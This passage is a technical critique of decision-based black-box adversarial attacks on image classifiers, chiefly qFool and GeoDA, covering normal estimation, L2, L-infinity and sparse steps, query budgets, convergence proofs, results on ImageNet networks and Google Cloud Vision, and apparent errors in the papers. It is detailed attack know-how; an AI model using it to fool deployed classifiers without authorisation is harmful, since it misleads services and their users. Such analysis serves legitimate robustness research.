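Liu and colleagues want the probes short enough that the boundary looks flat across the whole cloud. They take an even split between right and wrong labels as a sign of this, the same signal the Boundary Attack uses to set its step size. After each round they compute ρ, 0.5 minus the share of probes with a wrong label, and multiply the probe length by 1 + φρ, where φ is either +1 or −1 and starts at −1.

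If the classifier mislabels 90% of the probes, then ρ = −0.4 and the next probes are 1.4 times as long. Lengthening them is the right correction when they were too short to cross the boundary, which can happen because P itself lies slightly on the misclassified side.

The opposite case does not work as printed, because the formula reverses the sign of φ whenever ρ is positive. If only 30% of the probes get a wrong label, ρ = 0.2, φ changes from −1 to +1, and the next probes are 1.2 times as long. They should be shorter, and they would be if φ stayed at −1, which gives a factor of 0.8. On a flat boundary, about half of the probes or more get a wrong label, however long they are. A clear majority of right labels therefore suggests that the boundary curves around the wrong-class region, and that curvature affects longer probes more. The sign rule may be a misprint, or it may be meant to track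 the direction of the last correction.

Either way, the correction is slow, because each adjustment can lengthen the probes by at most half. If the attack adjusts the length once per round, four rounds allow three adjustments, which together lengthen the probes by at most a factor of 3.4. The attacker's first guess at the length therefore has to be roughly right.

### Sending the probes at once

The probes in a batch do not depend on one another's labels, so the attacker can draw all the noise vectors beforehand and submit them together. The Boundary Attack can't do this, because each of its steps starts where the last successful step ended. At about 10,000 queries, Liu and colleagues count some 500 successive iterations for the Boundary Attack and about three for qFool.

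The figure of three is a little generous. Binary search is sequential, because each query depends on the previous answer, and the greedy rule requires a search after every batch. With batches of 100 and ten queries per search, a budget of 10,000 queries would mean about 90 searches, one after another. Larger batches would reduce the waiting but make the stopping rule coarser. Parallel queries save time but don't reduce the number of images the attacker submits.

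### Aiming for a chosen class

A targeted attack starts from an image x_t that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The attacker searches along the line from x to x_t for the first boundary point, P₀, which can be very far from x. Liu and colleagues say that the boundary between two images this far apart cannot be treated as flat, so they do not use the long search along the normal.

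Their targeted version replaces it with a short step:

1. Estimate the normal at P, with "wrong label" now meaning the target label and every other label counting as "right".
2. Step a small distance δ from P along the estimate, into the target region, to a point Q = P + δŵ.
3. Search along the line from x towards Q for the boundary. The crossing is the new P.

The attacker repeats this until the line from x to P is parallel to the normal at P. The line then meets the boundary at a right angle, so no small move along the boundary brings P noticeably closer to x.

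In the two-pixel example with δ = 1 and a perfect normal, the first step goes from P = (4.333, 1) to Q = (4.933, 1.8). The line from the image at (1, 1) to Q crosses the boundary at (3.622, 1.533), which reduces the distance from the image from 3.33 to 2.68. The next two rounds reduce it to 2.32 and 2.15. The untargeted version would have reached the minimum of 2 in one round, so the small steps are slower on a flat boundary.

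As δ grows, the line from x to Q turns towards ŵ, and step 3 of the targeted attack approaches the untargeted search. So δ sets how far from P the attacker relies on the normal measured there. A small step also does less harm when the estimate is bad, because in 150,528 dimensions the random error in ŵ is nearly at right angles to the line from P to the nearest boundary point. On a nearly flat boundary, a short enough step therefore usually brings P closer to the image, whereas the untargeted search can end farther away than it began. Reza and colleagues therefore group targeted qFool with HopSkipJump and QEBA, which step inside and search back in the same way, and untargeted qFool with GeoDA.

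### Results against one chosen network at a time

Liu and colleagues attacked VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, three standard ImageNet networks, using 250 randomly chosen validation images. Like Brendel and colleagues, they measured error as the median squared perturbation per pixel value. For untargeted attacks, qFool always needed fewer queries than the Boundary Attack to reach a similar error.

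A separate comparison on 50 images allowed about 10,000 queries. The subspace version drew its probes from the lowest 75 × 75 image frequencies. Liu and colleagues chose that size using 250 training images, on which sizes from 70 × 70 to 90 × 90 worked about equally well. The numbers in brackets are L2 distances, calculated by multiplying each error by the number of pixel values and taking the square root.

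| Network | Boundary Attack | qFool, full space | qFool, subspace | DeepFool (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ (8.3) | 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3) | 6.15 × 10⁻⁶ (0.96) | 2.76 × 10⁻⁷ (0.20) |
| ResNet-50 | 1.15 × 10⁻³ (13.2) | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ (3.9) | 4.14 × 10⁻⁵ (2.5) | 1.71 × 10⁻⁷ (0.16) |
| Inception-v3 | 1.79 × 10⁻³ (21.9) | 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ (8.2) | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ (6.9) | 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ (0.41) |

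On ResNet-50, qFool's squared error is eleven times smaller than the Boundary Attack's, so its perturbation is 3.3 times shorter, or 5.3 times shorter in the subspace. With pixel values from 0 to 255, qFool typically changes each value by 2.6 in the full space and 1.6 in the subspace, compared with 8.6 for the Boundary Attack. The subspace shortened qFool's perturbation by 37% on ResNet-50, 27% on VGG-19 and 15% on Inception-v3.

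The conversion assumes 224 × 224 × 3 pixel values for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and 299 × 299 × 3 for Inception-v3. Liu and colleagues leave out the factor of 3 when they give the size of the space, but Rahmati and colleagues evidently included it. Their table for ResNet-50 lists L2 distances of 0.026 for DeepFool and 0.034 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. These are almost exactly the errors that Liu and colleagues report for the two attacks, 1.71 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.26 × 10⁻⁷, multiplied by the 150,528 pixel values. Someone seems to have forgotten the square root. If so, the distances should be 0.16 and 0.18. The table's qFool entries, 7.52 at 5,000 queries and 1.12 at 20,000, look sound, with the 3.9 above falling between them.

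If DeepFool's distance is taken as the minimum, qFool in the full space ended at 6.5 times the minimum on VGG-19, 25 times on ResNet-50 and 20 times on Inception-v3. With all 10,000 queries in a single estimate, the flat-boundary formula gives 5.0, 5.0 and 6.6 times. The VGG-19 result is close to the formula's, but the other two are three to five times worse, and splitting the budget among rounds explains only a little of that gap. Curved boundaries would produce such a gap, but so would badly sized probes, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

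The qFool paper also reports no success rate, as *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes. Untargeted qFool nearly always ends with *some* misclassified image, so the useful number would be the share of images whose perturbation stays below a fixed size. Liu and colleagues define such a threshold when they set up the problem, and claim a high fooling rate for the subspace version, but they report only medians, which don't show how large the perturbations were on the images where the attack did badly.

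Targeted attacks need far more queries. Liu and colleagues gave each of 250 images a random target class and a random starting image from that class. qFool was well ahead of the Boundary Attack over the first several thousand queries, but the two curves cross near 100,000, so an attacker who can make more queries than that has no reason to prefer qFool. The published algorithm keeps the step size δ constant, which may be part of the cause. Each step along a noisy estimate also pushes P sideways, and once P is close to the nearest boundary point, these pushes cancel the progress unless δ shrinks.

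In a smaller test, qFool made adversarial images of a school bus that the classifier labeled as a French loaf, a golden retriever or a sunflower, using three starting images for each target. After about 100,000 queries, the errors ranged from 3.08 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.91 × 10⁻⁴, all larger than qFool's untargeted error on ResNet-50 after a tenth as many queries. Starting from an image closer to the bus, pixel by pixel, did not particularly help. The closest and farthest of the nine starting images, with initial errors of 0.122 and 0.211, ended at 3.09 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.08 × 10⁻⁴.

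### Google Cloud Vision

Liu and colleagues also tried untargeted qFool on the commercial service Google Cloud Vision, which returns several tags for an image and a confidence score for each. They used only the top tag. After 1,500 queries, one image's top tag changed from "dog like mammal" to "hair", with an error of 7.53 × 10⁻⁵. After 500 queries, another's changed from "flag" to "sky", with an error of 2.66 × 10⁻⁶. On the 0–255 scale, these errors are typical changes of 2.2 and 0.4 per pixel value, too small to see.

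Liu and colleagues display these two examples but do not report how many images they tried or how often the attack failed, so the experiment shows that a few hundred queries *can* be enough, but not how often they are. The change of label is also milder than on ImageNet. A dog has hair, and a photograph of a flag may well contain sky, so the new top tag could be a true description that the service had ranked lower before. Swapping the order of two correct tags is probably easier than making a network classify a frog as a snake, as in one of the paper's ImageNet examples.

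## How does GeoDA find the smallest change under the L2, L1 and L-infinity norms?

qFool always searches from the image along the estimated normal, which gives the smallest change only when size means Euclidean length. GeoDA keeps the estimate and the search but adds a short calculation between them, which turns the normal into the best direction for whichever norm the attacker has chosen.

### The smallest step onto a hyperplane

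Suppose a hyperplane with unit normal w lies at distance r from the image. A step v reaches it when w · v = r. For any number p of at least 1, the Lp norm of the step is

‖v‖_p = (Σ |v_i|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the L1 norm, and setting p = 2 gives the L2 norm, or Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the norm approaches the L-infinity norm.

Hölder's inequality generalises the rule that w · v can never exceed the product of the two Euclidean lengths:

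w · v ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖v‖_p, where q = p/(p − 1).

Since w · v = r for every step that reaches the hyperplane, no such step can have a norm below r / ‖w‖_q. A step attains this minimum when each v_i has the same sign as w_i and |v_i|^p is proportional to |w_i|^q. Taking the p-th root makes |v_i| proportional to |w_i|^(q/p), and q/p equals q − 1. The condition w · v = r then fixes the scale:

v = r |w|^(q−1) sign(w) / Σ |w_i|^q.

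Here sign(w) replaces each coordinate by +1 or −1, and the powers and products apply to one coordinate at a time.

The exponent q − 1 determines how the attacker spreads the change over the pixels. Under L2 it is 1, so each pixel changes in proportion to its weight in the normal w. Under L-infinity it is 0, so every pixel changes by the same amount, and the sign of its weight sets the direction. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and in the limit the whole change goes to the pixel with the largest weight.

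For w = (0.8, 0.6) and r = 1, the formula gives these steps:

| Norm to minimise | Step v | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| L-infinity | (0.714, 0.714) | 1.01 | 0.714 | 1.43 |
| L1 | (1.25, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

All three steps end on the hyperplane, because 0.8 times the first change plus 0.6 times the second is 1 in each row.

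Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same formula for DeepFool. They also use r / ‖w‖_q to decide which rival class is nearest, so the nearest class can depend on the norm. Suppose a second class has a boundary with normal (1, 0) at L2 distance 1.1. The first boundary is closer under L2 (1 against 1.1), but the second is closer under L1 (1.1 against 1.25).

### The formula GeoDA prints

The GeoDA paper's general formula (equation 13) leaves out the factor |w|^(q−1), so for every p it gives a multiple of sign(ŵ) as the direction. This is correct for L-infinity but wrong for every other norm, except in special cases such as when all coordinates of the normal have the same absolute value.

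If an L2 attacker used the signs of w = (0.8, 0.6) instead of w itself, the perturbation would be only 1% longer. The increase would be larger in 150,528 dimensions. At realistic query budgets the estimate ŵ is mostly random error, and replacing it by its signs multiplies its cosine with the true normal by 0.80. The perturbation becomes about 25% longer, and the attacker would need 57% more probes to make up for it.

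Equation 13 looks like a misprint rather than an error in the L2 attack, since Rahmati and colleagues move the image along ŵ itself in both their text on the L2 case and their convergence proof. The pseudocode has another mistake. It searches along v_t, the direction computed for the chosen norm, to find the distance at which the label changes, but then moves the image by that distance along ŵ. The two directions are the same for L2 but not for L-infinity. In the example above, the L-infinity search returns 0.714, and moving that far along (0.8, 0.6) covers 71% of the way to the boundary. With an ImageNet-sized image and a normal whose coordinates follow a bell curve, it would cover about 0.3%. The update rule in the paper's text correctly moves the image along v_t.

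A reimplementation of the attack should therefore take the direction from DeepFool's formula. It can be checked against GeoDA.py, the file that contains the attack in the official code, which thisisalirah published as *Geometric Decision-based Attack (GeoDA)*.

### The loop

With the corrected direction, a round of GeoDA for L2 or L-infinity adds one step to a round of untargeted qFool. After estimating the normal, the attacker computes a direction v_t, then searches along it from the original image. For L2, v_t is the estimate ŵ itself, and for L-infinity it is the signs of ŵ. The attacker decides how many probes each round will get before the first round, so one binary search per round is enough.

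Under the L2 norm, GeoDA differs from qFool only in how it divides the queries, and Rahmati and colleagues describe qFool as a special case of their framework.

The L-infinity attack measures its normals farther from the image than the L2 attack does. If the coordinates of w follow a bell curve, the best L-infinity step has a Euclidean length 25% greater than the best L2 step. The boundary has to stay flat over that longer distance, but this matters little compared with the sideways error that remains in either attack after a few thousand labels.

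### Which errors in the estimate matter

Each norm uses a different part of the normal, so the same wrong estimate can be harmless under one norm and very harmful under another. For two poor estimates of the earlier normal, w = (0.8, 0.6), the table gives the distance to the boundary along the resulting direction, divided by the minimum distance for that norm.

| Estimate | Angle from w | L2 | L-infinity | L1 |
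|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.995, −0.1) | 43° | 1.36 | 7 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 47° | 1.48 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under L2, only the angle between the estimated normal and the true normal matters. Under L-infinity, a small error can make the step much longer if it flips the sign of a coordinate with a large weight. In the first row, the second pixel moves the wrong way and cancels most of the first pixel's progress. In general, if a share f of the total weight Σ|w_i| is on coordinates with the wrong sign, the L-infinity distance is 1/(1 − 2f) times the minimum, which is twice the minimum at f = 0.25 and ten times at f = 0.45. Under L1, the attacker changes a single pixel, so it only has to pick the one with the largest weight and move it in the right direction.

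The signs of w's coordinates are hard to estimate in high dimensions. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, a full-space estimate has the right sign on 52% of them with 1,000 probes, 55% with 5,000 and 59% with 20,000. Even at 52%, about 6,200 more of the 150,528 coordinates move the image towards the boundary than away from it. The resulting L-infinity distance at 1,000 probes is about 15 times the minimum, the same ratio as for L2.

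Finding the largest coordinate is much harder. After N probes, each coordinate of the averaged vector has a random error of about 1/√N, and the largest of the 150,528 errors is typically 4.5 times that. A pixel stands out reliably only if its true weight exceeds about 5.6/√N. At 1,000 probes that threshold is 0.18, or 69 times the weight of an average pixel, and at 10,000 probes it is still 22 times that weight. Restricting the noise to low frequencies reduces the random error, but the resulting smooth estimate gives neighbouring pixels similar weights and so cannot single out an isolated one.

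### Convergence is proved only for L2

Rahmati and colleagues prove that the loop reaches the smallest L2 perturbation if the attacker knows the normals exactly and the boundary does not bend too sharply. The proof tracks the angle between successive normals and relies on Euclidean geometry, so it does not carry over to L-infinity. A small example shows that the claim itself can fail there.

This example uses the same curved boundary as the qFool example. The image is at (0, 0), and the wrong-class region is a disc of radius 5 centred at (0, 7). The nearest point under both norms is (0, 2). We assume the attacker starts at the boundary point (3, 3) and measures every normal perfectly.

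Under L2, the distance falls towards 2, as it did for qFool. Under L-infinity, the attacker searches along the signs of the normal. The normal at (3, 3) is (−0.6, 0.8), so the search follows (−1, 1) and reaches the boundary at (−3, 3). The normal there is (0.6, 0.8), so the next search follows (1, 1) and returns to (3, 3). The attack alternates between these two points forever, with an L-infinity norm of 3, although the minimum is 2.

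A coordinate's sign flips when its weight passes through zero, so a small change in the normal can cause a large change in the step. Averaging the two directions would break the cycle here, because the average points straight at (0, 2). It is unclear how often real networks produce such cycles. Among 150,528 pixel values, only those with weights near zero would keep flipping, and random sign errors probably do more damage. Still, the case for the L-infinity attack rests on its experimental results, which were good compared with those of other attacks at the time.

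### Sparse attacks and the limits of a pixel

Unlike the L2 and L-infinity steps, the L1 step makes one very large change to a single pixel value. If the coordinates of w follow a bell curve, the largest is about 0.012, so that change has to be 86 times as large as the L2 step. The smallest L2 perturbation that DeepFool finds on ResNet-50 is about 0.16 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The L1 step would therefore have to change one value by about 14, but the scale allows a change of at most 1.

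Clipping the L1 result back into the valid range doesn't work either. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tried this in *SparseFool*, using the L1 version of DeepFool on VGG-16. The attack changed 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 per image, and fooled the network almost every time, but after clipping it succeeded on only 13% of the images. Clipping during the attack gave no improvement. Clipping does little harm under L2 and L-infinity, because nearly every pixel moves by a small amount and few leave the range.

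The pixel limits also affect gradient-based attacks. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that established L1 attacks of this kind are weaker than they could be because they don't fully account for the limits. The paper's own attack builds them in, and it showed that earlier work had overestimated how robust some networks were.

So the limits have to be part of the problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to w · (x + v) = w · x_B and l ≤ x + v ≤ u,

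where l and u are the lowest and highest allowed values of each pixel. For a hyperplane this has a simple exact solution. A unit of change at pixel i brings the image |w_i| closer to the hyperplane, so the attacker spends the change where |w_i| is largest. When that pixel reaches its limit, the attacker goes on to the next largest, and so on until the image arrives. SparseFool, the white-box attack of Modas and colleagues, does this one coordinate at a time.

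In this example, an image has five pixels with values between 0 and 1 and lies at distance 0.6 from a hyperplane. The table lists the pixels in order of weight. A pixel's gain is how much closer the image gets to the hyperplane when the attacker pushes that pixel to its limit.

| Weight in w | Pixel value | Limit | Gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
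| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Without limits on pixel values, the attacker would raise the first pixel by 0.857, to 1.657. With limits, raising that pixel as far as allowed covers less than a quarter of the distance to the hyperplane. SparseFool's solver pushes the first two pixels to their limits, then raises the third by 0.4 to reach the hyperplane, for a total change of 1.2.

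GeoDA's sparse version solves nearly the same problem by a binary search over k, the number of pixel values it changes. For each k it tries, it sorts the coordinates of ŵ by absolute value, pushes the pixel values at the top k to their limits in the direction of ŵ's signs, and checks whether the result has reached the estimated hyperplane. If one k is enough, every larger k is too, so the binary search finds the smallest, which is 3 in the example. For an ImageNet image the search takes 18 checks, which the attacker computes without querying the model. The attacker uses queries only in the L2 version of GeoDA, which it runs first to get x_B.

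Sorting by weight minimises the L1 norm, but Rahmati and colleagues score the attack by how many coordinates it changes, and sorting by gain would be better for that. In the table, the second and third pixels together gain 0.66, so two pixels would be enough instead of three. When every changed pixel counts equally, a pixel that is already nearly white or black is a poor choice even if its weight is large.

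### One attempt, and a margin for error

The search never queries the classifier, so it can't correct a wrong hyperplane. If the estimated normal is off, or if the boundary bends away between x_B and the candidate, the classifier still returns the right label and the attack fails on that image. The hyperplane also has to stay accurate over a long distance when the candidate is sparse. A candidate that changes 3,500 values by half the range on average is about 30 from the image in Euclidean distance, while the L2 attack at large budgets ends within a few units.

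Modas and colleagues had this problem even with exact gradients. They expected one step to be enough, but many images kept their label because the boundary was flat only locally. SparseFool therefore repeats the step, computing a new hyperplane at each point it reaches. GeoDA makes one attempt, perhaps because each new hyperplane would need thousands of new labels.

GeoDA aims past the boundary by replacing x_B with x_B + ζ(x_B − x), where ζ is at least 0. This moves the target hyperplane from distance r to (1 + ζ)r. With ζ = 0.5 in the five-pixel example, the target moves from 0.6 to 0.9 and the attacker has to change four pixels. Some margin is almost unavoidable because a candidate that only just reaches the estimated hyperplane is about as likely to fall short of the real boundary as to cross it, even if the boundary is flat.

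Rahmati and colleagues report that with a larger ζ, the attack fools the classifier more often and changes more of the image. They describe the second effect as an increase in "sparsity", which can mislead because they define sparsity as the percentage of coordinates changed. SparseFool has the same parameter in the form 1 + ζ. Modas and colleagues set 1 + ζ to 1 for handwritten digits and to 3 for CIFAR-10's colour photographs, so for the photographs they aimed three times as far as the estimated boundary.

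### Sparse results

Rahmati and colleagues tested the sparse attack on ImageNet and compared it with SparseFool. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changed, and the last column gives medians.

| Attack | Queries | Fooling rate | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.44% | 4.29% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.25% | 3.04% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.17% | 2.36% |
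| SparseFool (white-box) | – | 100% | 0.23% |

For a 224 × 224 colour image, GeoDA's percentages come to about 6,460, 4,580 and 3,550 changed values. Fooling nine images in ten with 500 labels is impressive, but the comparison with SparseFool is rougher than it appears in the table. The SparseFool figures match those that Modas and colleagues report for ResNet-101, whereas GeoDA attacked ResNet-50. Modas and colleagues also count pixels, each of which has three colour values, while GeoDA counts the values separately. SparseFool's 0.23% is about 115 pixels, or between 115 and 346 values, so GeoDA at 10,000 queries changes between 10 and 31 times as many values.

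Twenty times as many queries raised the fooling rate by less than three points. That is about ten images if the test used the same 350 images as the paper's other experiments, but it may not have, because none of the three rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 350. The extra queries mainly reduced the number of changed values, by a factor of 1.8. On a flat boundary, a single estimate from 20 times as many probes would bring x_B about 4.5 times closer, and the number of values to change should fall by at least that factor. Curvature or a larger ζ at the larger budgets could explain the difference.

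Many of the changed values probably move in the wrong direction. If the attacker used 10,000 probes on one full-space estimate, about 70% of the signs would be correct among the top 2.4% of coordinates, compared with 56% over all coordinates. A white-box attack gets the signs from the gradient, which is a large part of why it needs so few changes.

The results also lack a control that Modas and colleagues ran for SparseFool. They set as many randomly chosen values to black or white as SparseFool typically changes, and this fooled ResNet-101 on 13.2% of the images. GeoDA changes at least ten times as many values, so an equal number of random changes would presumably fool the network more often. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the 88 to 91% comes from the estimated normal and how much from simply changing so many values.

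The sparse changes are also easy to see. Rahmati and colleagues magnify the L2 and L-infinity perturbations in their pictures to make them visible, but leave the sparse ones as they are. To make sparse changes less visible, Modas and colleagues suggest narrowing the bounds l and u to a band around each original pixel value, which could also be done in GeoDA. With a band of ±25 on the 0–255 scale, SparseFool changed only slightly more pixels than with the full range and still fooled the network every time. A narrower band would hurt GeoDA more, because changing each value gains less and the attacker has to go further down a ranking that is mostly noise.

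## How should a fixed number of queries be divided among the rounds?

A GeoDA attacker has to decide before the first round how many probes each round will get. If the boundary were flat, a single round would be best because, as with qFool, each new round discards the labels from the one before.

On real networks, Rahmati and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the queries: a single round, equal rounds, and rounds that grow by a constant factor. The growing rounds gave the smallest perturbations and the single round gave the largest. On a flat boundary the single round would have given the smallest, so the normal at the first boundary point must differ from the normal close to the image. Curvature is the natural explanation, but the first boundary point is also an image with heavy random noise, and the boundary near such images may be unusual in other ways.

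### What a round gains on a curved boundary

GeoDA's first theorem concerns an attacker who measures every normal exactly, so curvature is the only source of error. Suppose the wrong-class region is a disc of radius R and the image lies outside it, at distance r. The best direction points at the centre of the disc. In round t the attacker searches in a direction off by an angle θ_t and reaches the boundary at distance r_t.

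The image, the centre and the new boundary point form a triangle. Its angle at the image is θ_t. The normal at the new boundary point also points at the centre, so the triangle's angle at the centre is the error of the next search direction, θ_{t+1}. The law of sines gives

R / sin θ_t = r_t / sin θ_{t+1}, and so sin θ_{t+1} = (r_t / R) sin θ_t.

In the curved example in the qFool section, R was 5, and the first search was off by 32 degrees and ended at distance 2.60. By this rule, the sine of the next error should be (2.60/5) × sin 32° = 0.276, which gives the 16 degrees in that section's table. The rule is the same when the boundary curves around the image instead of away from it. It also holds for a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, because the image, the centre and the boundary point always lie in one plane.

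The error shrinks in every round in which r_t is smaller than R. (Some starting points are too far out for this, and the attack can then fail.) Near the end r_t is almost r, so each round multiplies the angle by about r/R. For small angles the excess distance r_t − r is proportional to the square of the angle. Each round therefore leaves a fraction

λ = (r/R)² = (κr)²

of the excess, where κ = 1/R is the curvature. This fraction is the contraction factor.

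Theorem 1 of the GeoDA paper states that if κr < 1, the distances converge linearly to the minimum, meaning that the fraction left by each round tends to a constant λ below 1. That conclusion agrees with the derivation above, but the value of λ in the proof does not. Both the paper and its published supplement give

λ = r²(R − r) / (R²(R + r)).

The proof combines two formulas that belong to different pictures. It takes the distance to the boundary from the case in which the image lies inside the circle, and the angle at the centre from the case in which it lies outside. For R = 2 and r = 1 the printed formula gives 0.083, while (r/R)² gives 0.25. Running the rounds with exact normals, from a boundary point at distance 1.5, settles the matter:

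| Round | Distance | Excess over the minimum | Fraction of the excess left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5000 | 0.5000 | – |
| 1 | 1.1966 | 0.1966 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.0580 | 0.0580 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.0152 | 0.0152 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.25 |

The printed value is at most about 0.09 for any curvature, which implies that every round eventually removes at least 91% of the excess. This is far too optimistic for sharply curved boundaries. At κr = 0.9, the printed formula implies that 4% of the excess remains after a round, but the correct figure is 81%.

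When the boundary bends away from the image, the distance rises with the angle, as it must for the attack to work. In another error, the proof mistakenly has the distance falling as the angle grows, which would make every round lengthen the perturbation.

The curvature of a real boundary varies with direction. Close to the nearest point, each round multiplies the sideways error in direction i by κ_i r, where κ_i is the boundary's curvature in that direction. After many rounds only the errors in the most curved directions remain, so the largest κ_i sets the final rate. The total error can shrink faster in early rounds. A random starting point is displaced about equally in all 150,527 directions, so if only ten of them are strongly curved, those ten hold a tiny part of the total error.

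*HopSkipJumpAttack* has a comparable theorem, also for exact normals. It bounds 1 − cos of the angle between the normal and the line from the image to the boundary point, which for small angles is proportional to the excess distance on a sphere. After t rounds this quantity is at most c t^(q−1), where c is a constant and q lies between 1/2 and 1. Shrinking the bound by a factor of 1,000 would take more than a million rounds, whereas GeoDA needs five rounds at λ = 0.25 for the same reduction. The comparison somewhat favors GeoDA, because HopSkipJump's theorem gives only an upper limit and covers boundaries of much more general shape. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker, since the attack may converge to a boundary point that is not the nearest one, even though the line meets the boundary there at a right angle.

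### Adding the error from a limited budget

With a finite number of probes, each round adds an error of its own. Theorem 2 combines the two sources. After T rounds with N₁, …, N_T probes, it puts the excess distance within

λ^T (r₀ − r) ± e(N), where e(N) = γ Σ λ^(T−i) r_i / √N_i.

Here r₀ is the distance of the first boundary point, and γ is the constant from Lemma 2, about 390 in the full image space at 95% confidence. The first term is the error from curvature that remains after T rounds. In the second term, round i adds an error proportional to r_i/√N_i, and each of the T − i later rounds multiplies that error by λ.

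One round does badly because of the first term. Rahmati and colleagues point out that even with unlimited queries, a single round cannot reduce the excess below λ(r₀ − r). In their experiments, the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 47.92 after 1,000 queries, so 50 is a reasonable guess for the starting distance. With λ = 0.6 and a minimum distance of 0.16, curvature alone would leave an excess of 30 after one round, 2.3 after six, 0.3 after ten and 0.04 after fourteen.

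### The allocation rule

Once the number of rounds is fixed, the attacker can change only the second term. Theorem 3 minimises it for a budget of N probes. Dropping the factors that are the same for every round leaves

minimise Σ λ^(−i) r_i / √N_i subject to Σ N_i ≤ N.

More probes always help, so the attacker spends the whole budget. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a price α per probe and sets the derivative for each round to zero:

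λ^(−i) r_i / (2 N_i^(3/2)) = α.

The left side is the amount by which one extra probe in round i would reduce the error. At the best division this amount is the same in every round, because otherwise moving a probe from one round to another would help. Solving for N_i gives

N_i = (λ^(−i) r_i / 2α)^(2/3).

Rahmati and colleagues then treat r_i as constant, on the grounds that it approaches r after many rounds. With that simplification, each round gets λ^(−2/3) times as many probes as the one before:

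N_t = N λ^(−2t/3) / Σ λ^(−2i/3).

The number of queries per round grows geometrically, at a rate set by λ. If λ is close to 0, nearly all queries go to the last round, and if λ is 1, every round gets the same number. The intuition is that errors in early rounds have time to fade, while errors in the last round directly affect the final image. Rahmati and colleagues borrow the idea from work on training neural networks with batches that grow over time.

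The formula needs a number of rounds as well as λ. The theoretical bound is little help in choosing the number of rounds, because extra rounds barely raise the query error and keep shrinking the curvature term. With λ = 0.6, going from ten rounds to infinitely many raises the query error by only 5%. But the extra rounds would come at the start, with too few probes to be useful, and each would need its own binary search. GeoDA therefore sets the first round at 70 probes and solves for the number of rounds.

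For λ = 0.6 the growth factor is 0.6^(−2/3) = 1.41. Rounds of 70, 98, 138 and so on add up to 775 probes after five rounds and 1,159 after six. The budget of 1,000 falls between them, at 5.6 rounds, which rounds to 6. The same calculation gives all three round counts in the paper's results:

| Budget | Solution for T | Rounds reported | First round | Last round | Last round's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
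| 1,000 | 5.6 | 6 | 60 | 332 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 9.98 | 10 | 70 | 1,493 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 13.98 | 14 | 70 | 5,822 | 29% |

(The round sizes come from the formula, with T rounded to a whole number and the binary searches left out.)

The last round's share settles at about 29%, so on a flat boundary this division would make the perturbation 1.9 times as long as with a single round. qFool's greedy rule instead used two to four rounds and put most of its queries into the last one.

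### Where the value 0.6 comes from

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ by trial rather than calculating it from a measured curvature. They ran GeoDA with different values on ten images, separate from the 350 they used for the main results, and kept the value that worked well. Performance was worst when λ was close to 0 or 1. In their comparison of the three divisions, where the single round did worst, they used λ = 0.6 for the growing rounds.

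Ten images is a small sample, but the contraction factor does not have to be chosen precisely. If the true factor were 0.6 and the attacker divided the budget over ten rounds as if it were 0.5 or 0.7, the query error in Theorem 2 would rise by less than 3%. Dividing the budget equally would raise the error by 11% with six rounds, 28% with ten and 47% with fourteen.

The penalty for equal rounds also depends on the number of rounds. If the first round stays at 70 probes, λ = 1 makes every round 70 probes, and a budget of 20,000 would allow about 286 rounds. The last estimate would then use only 70 labels, which on a flat boundary leads to a perturbation 58 times the minimum. Equal rounds of this size would therefore do badly for reasons that have little to do with the exponent 2/3.

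The comparison with qFool is the closest thing to a test of the rule against another sensible one, since under L2 the two attacks differ only in how they divide the queries. In Rahmati and colleagues' table for ResNet-50, without a subspace, GeoDA's median perturbation is 27% smaller than qFool's at 1,000 queries (11.76 against 16.05), 55% smaller at 5,000 (3.35 against 7.52), and only 5% smaller at 20,000 (1.06 against 1.12). The division seems to matter a lot at moderate budgets and very little at the largest one, a pattern that Theorem 3 does not predict.

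### Does the theory support the rule?

The proof of Theorem 2 has two gaps. The first is in its starting claim, that the estimated normal ŵ and the true normal w differ by at most γ/√N. Both are unit vectors, so they can never differ by more than 2, and the bound is uninformative until γ/√N drops below 2. In the full image space that takes about 38,000 probes in one round, slightly more than d/4. With a budget of 20,000, GeoDA's largest round has 5,822 probes, which gives a bound of 5.1. A first round of 70 probes gives a bound of 47.

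Even this is generous, because Lemma 2 applies before normalisation. Correcting for that brings back the earlier figure of about 240,000 probes.

The subspace version does slightly better. Reza and colleagues' default setting for GeoDA reduces each side of the image by a factor of 5.17, which leaves about 5,630 dimensions. The uncorrected bound then drops below 2 at about 1,500 probes, and each of the last four rounds of a 20,000-query attack uses more than that. The corrected bound drops below 2 at about 9,400 probes, which is more than any round uses.

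The other gap is in the step from the normal to the distance. The proof sets the distance equal to r_t times the length of ŵ and then bounds how far that length can be from 1. But the attack has already normalized ŵ to length 1, so this step would imply that a bad estimate doesn't lengthen the perturbation. The perturbation gets longer as the angle between ŵ and w grows, and the proof never uses that angle.

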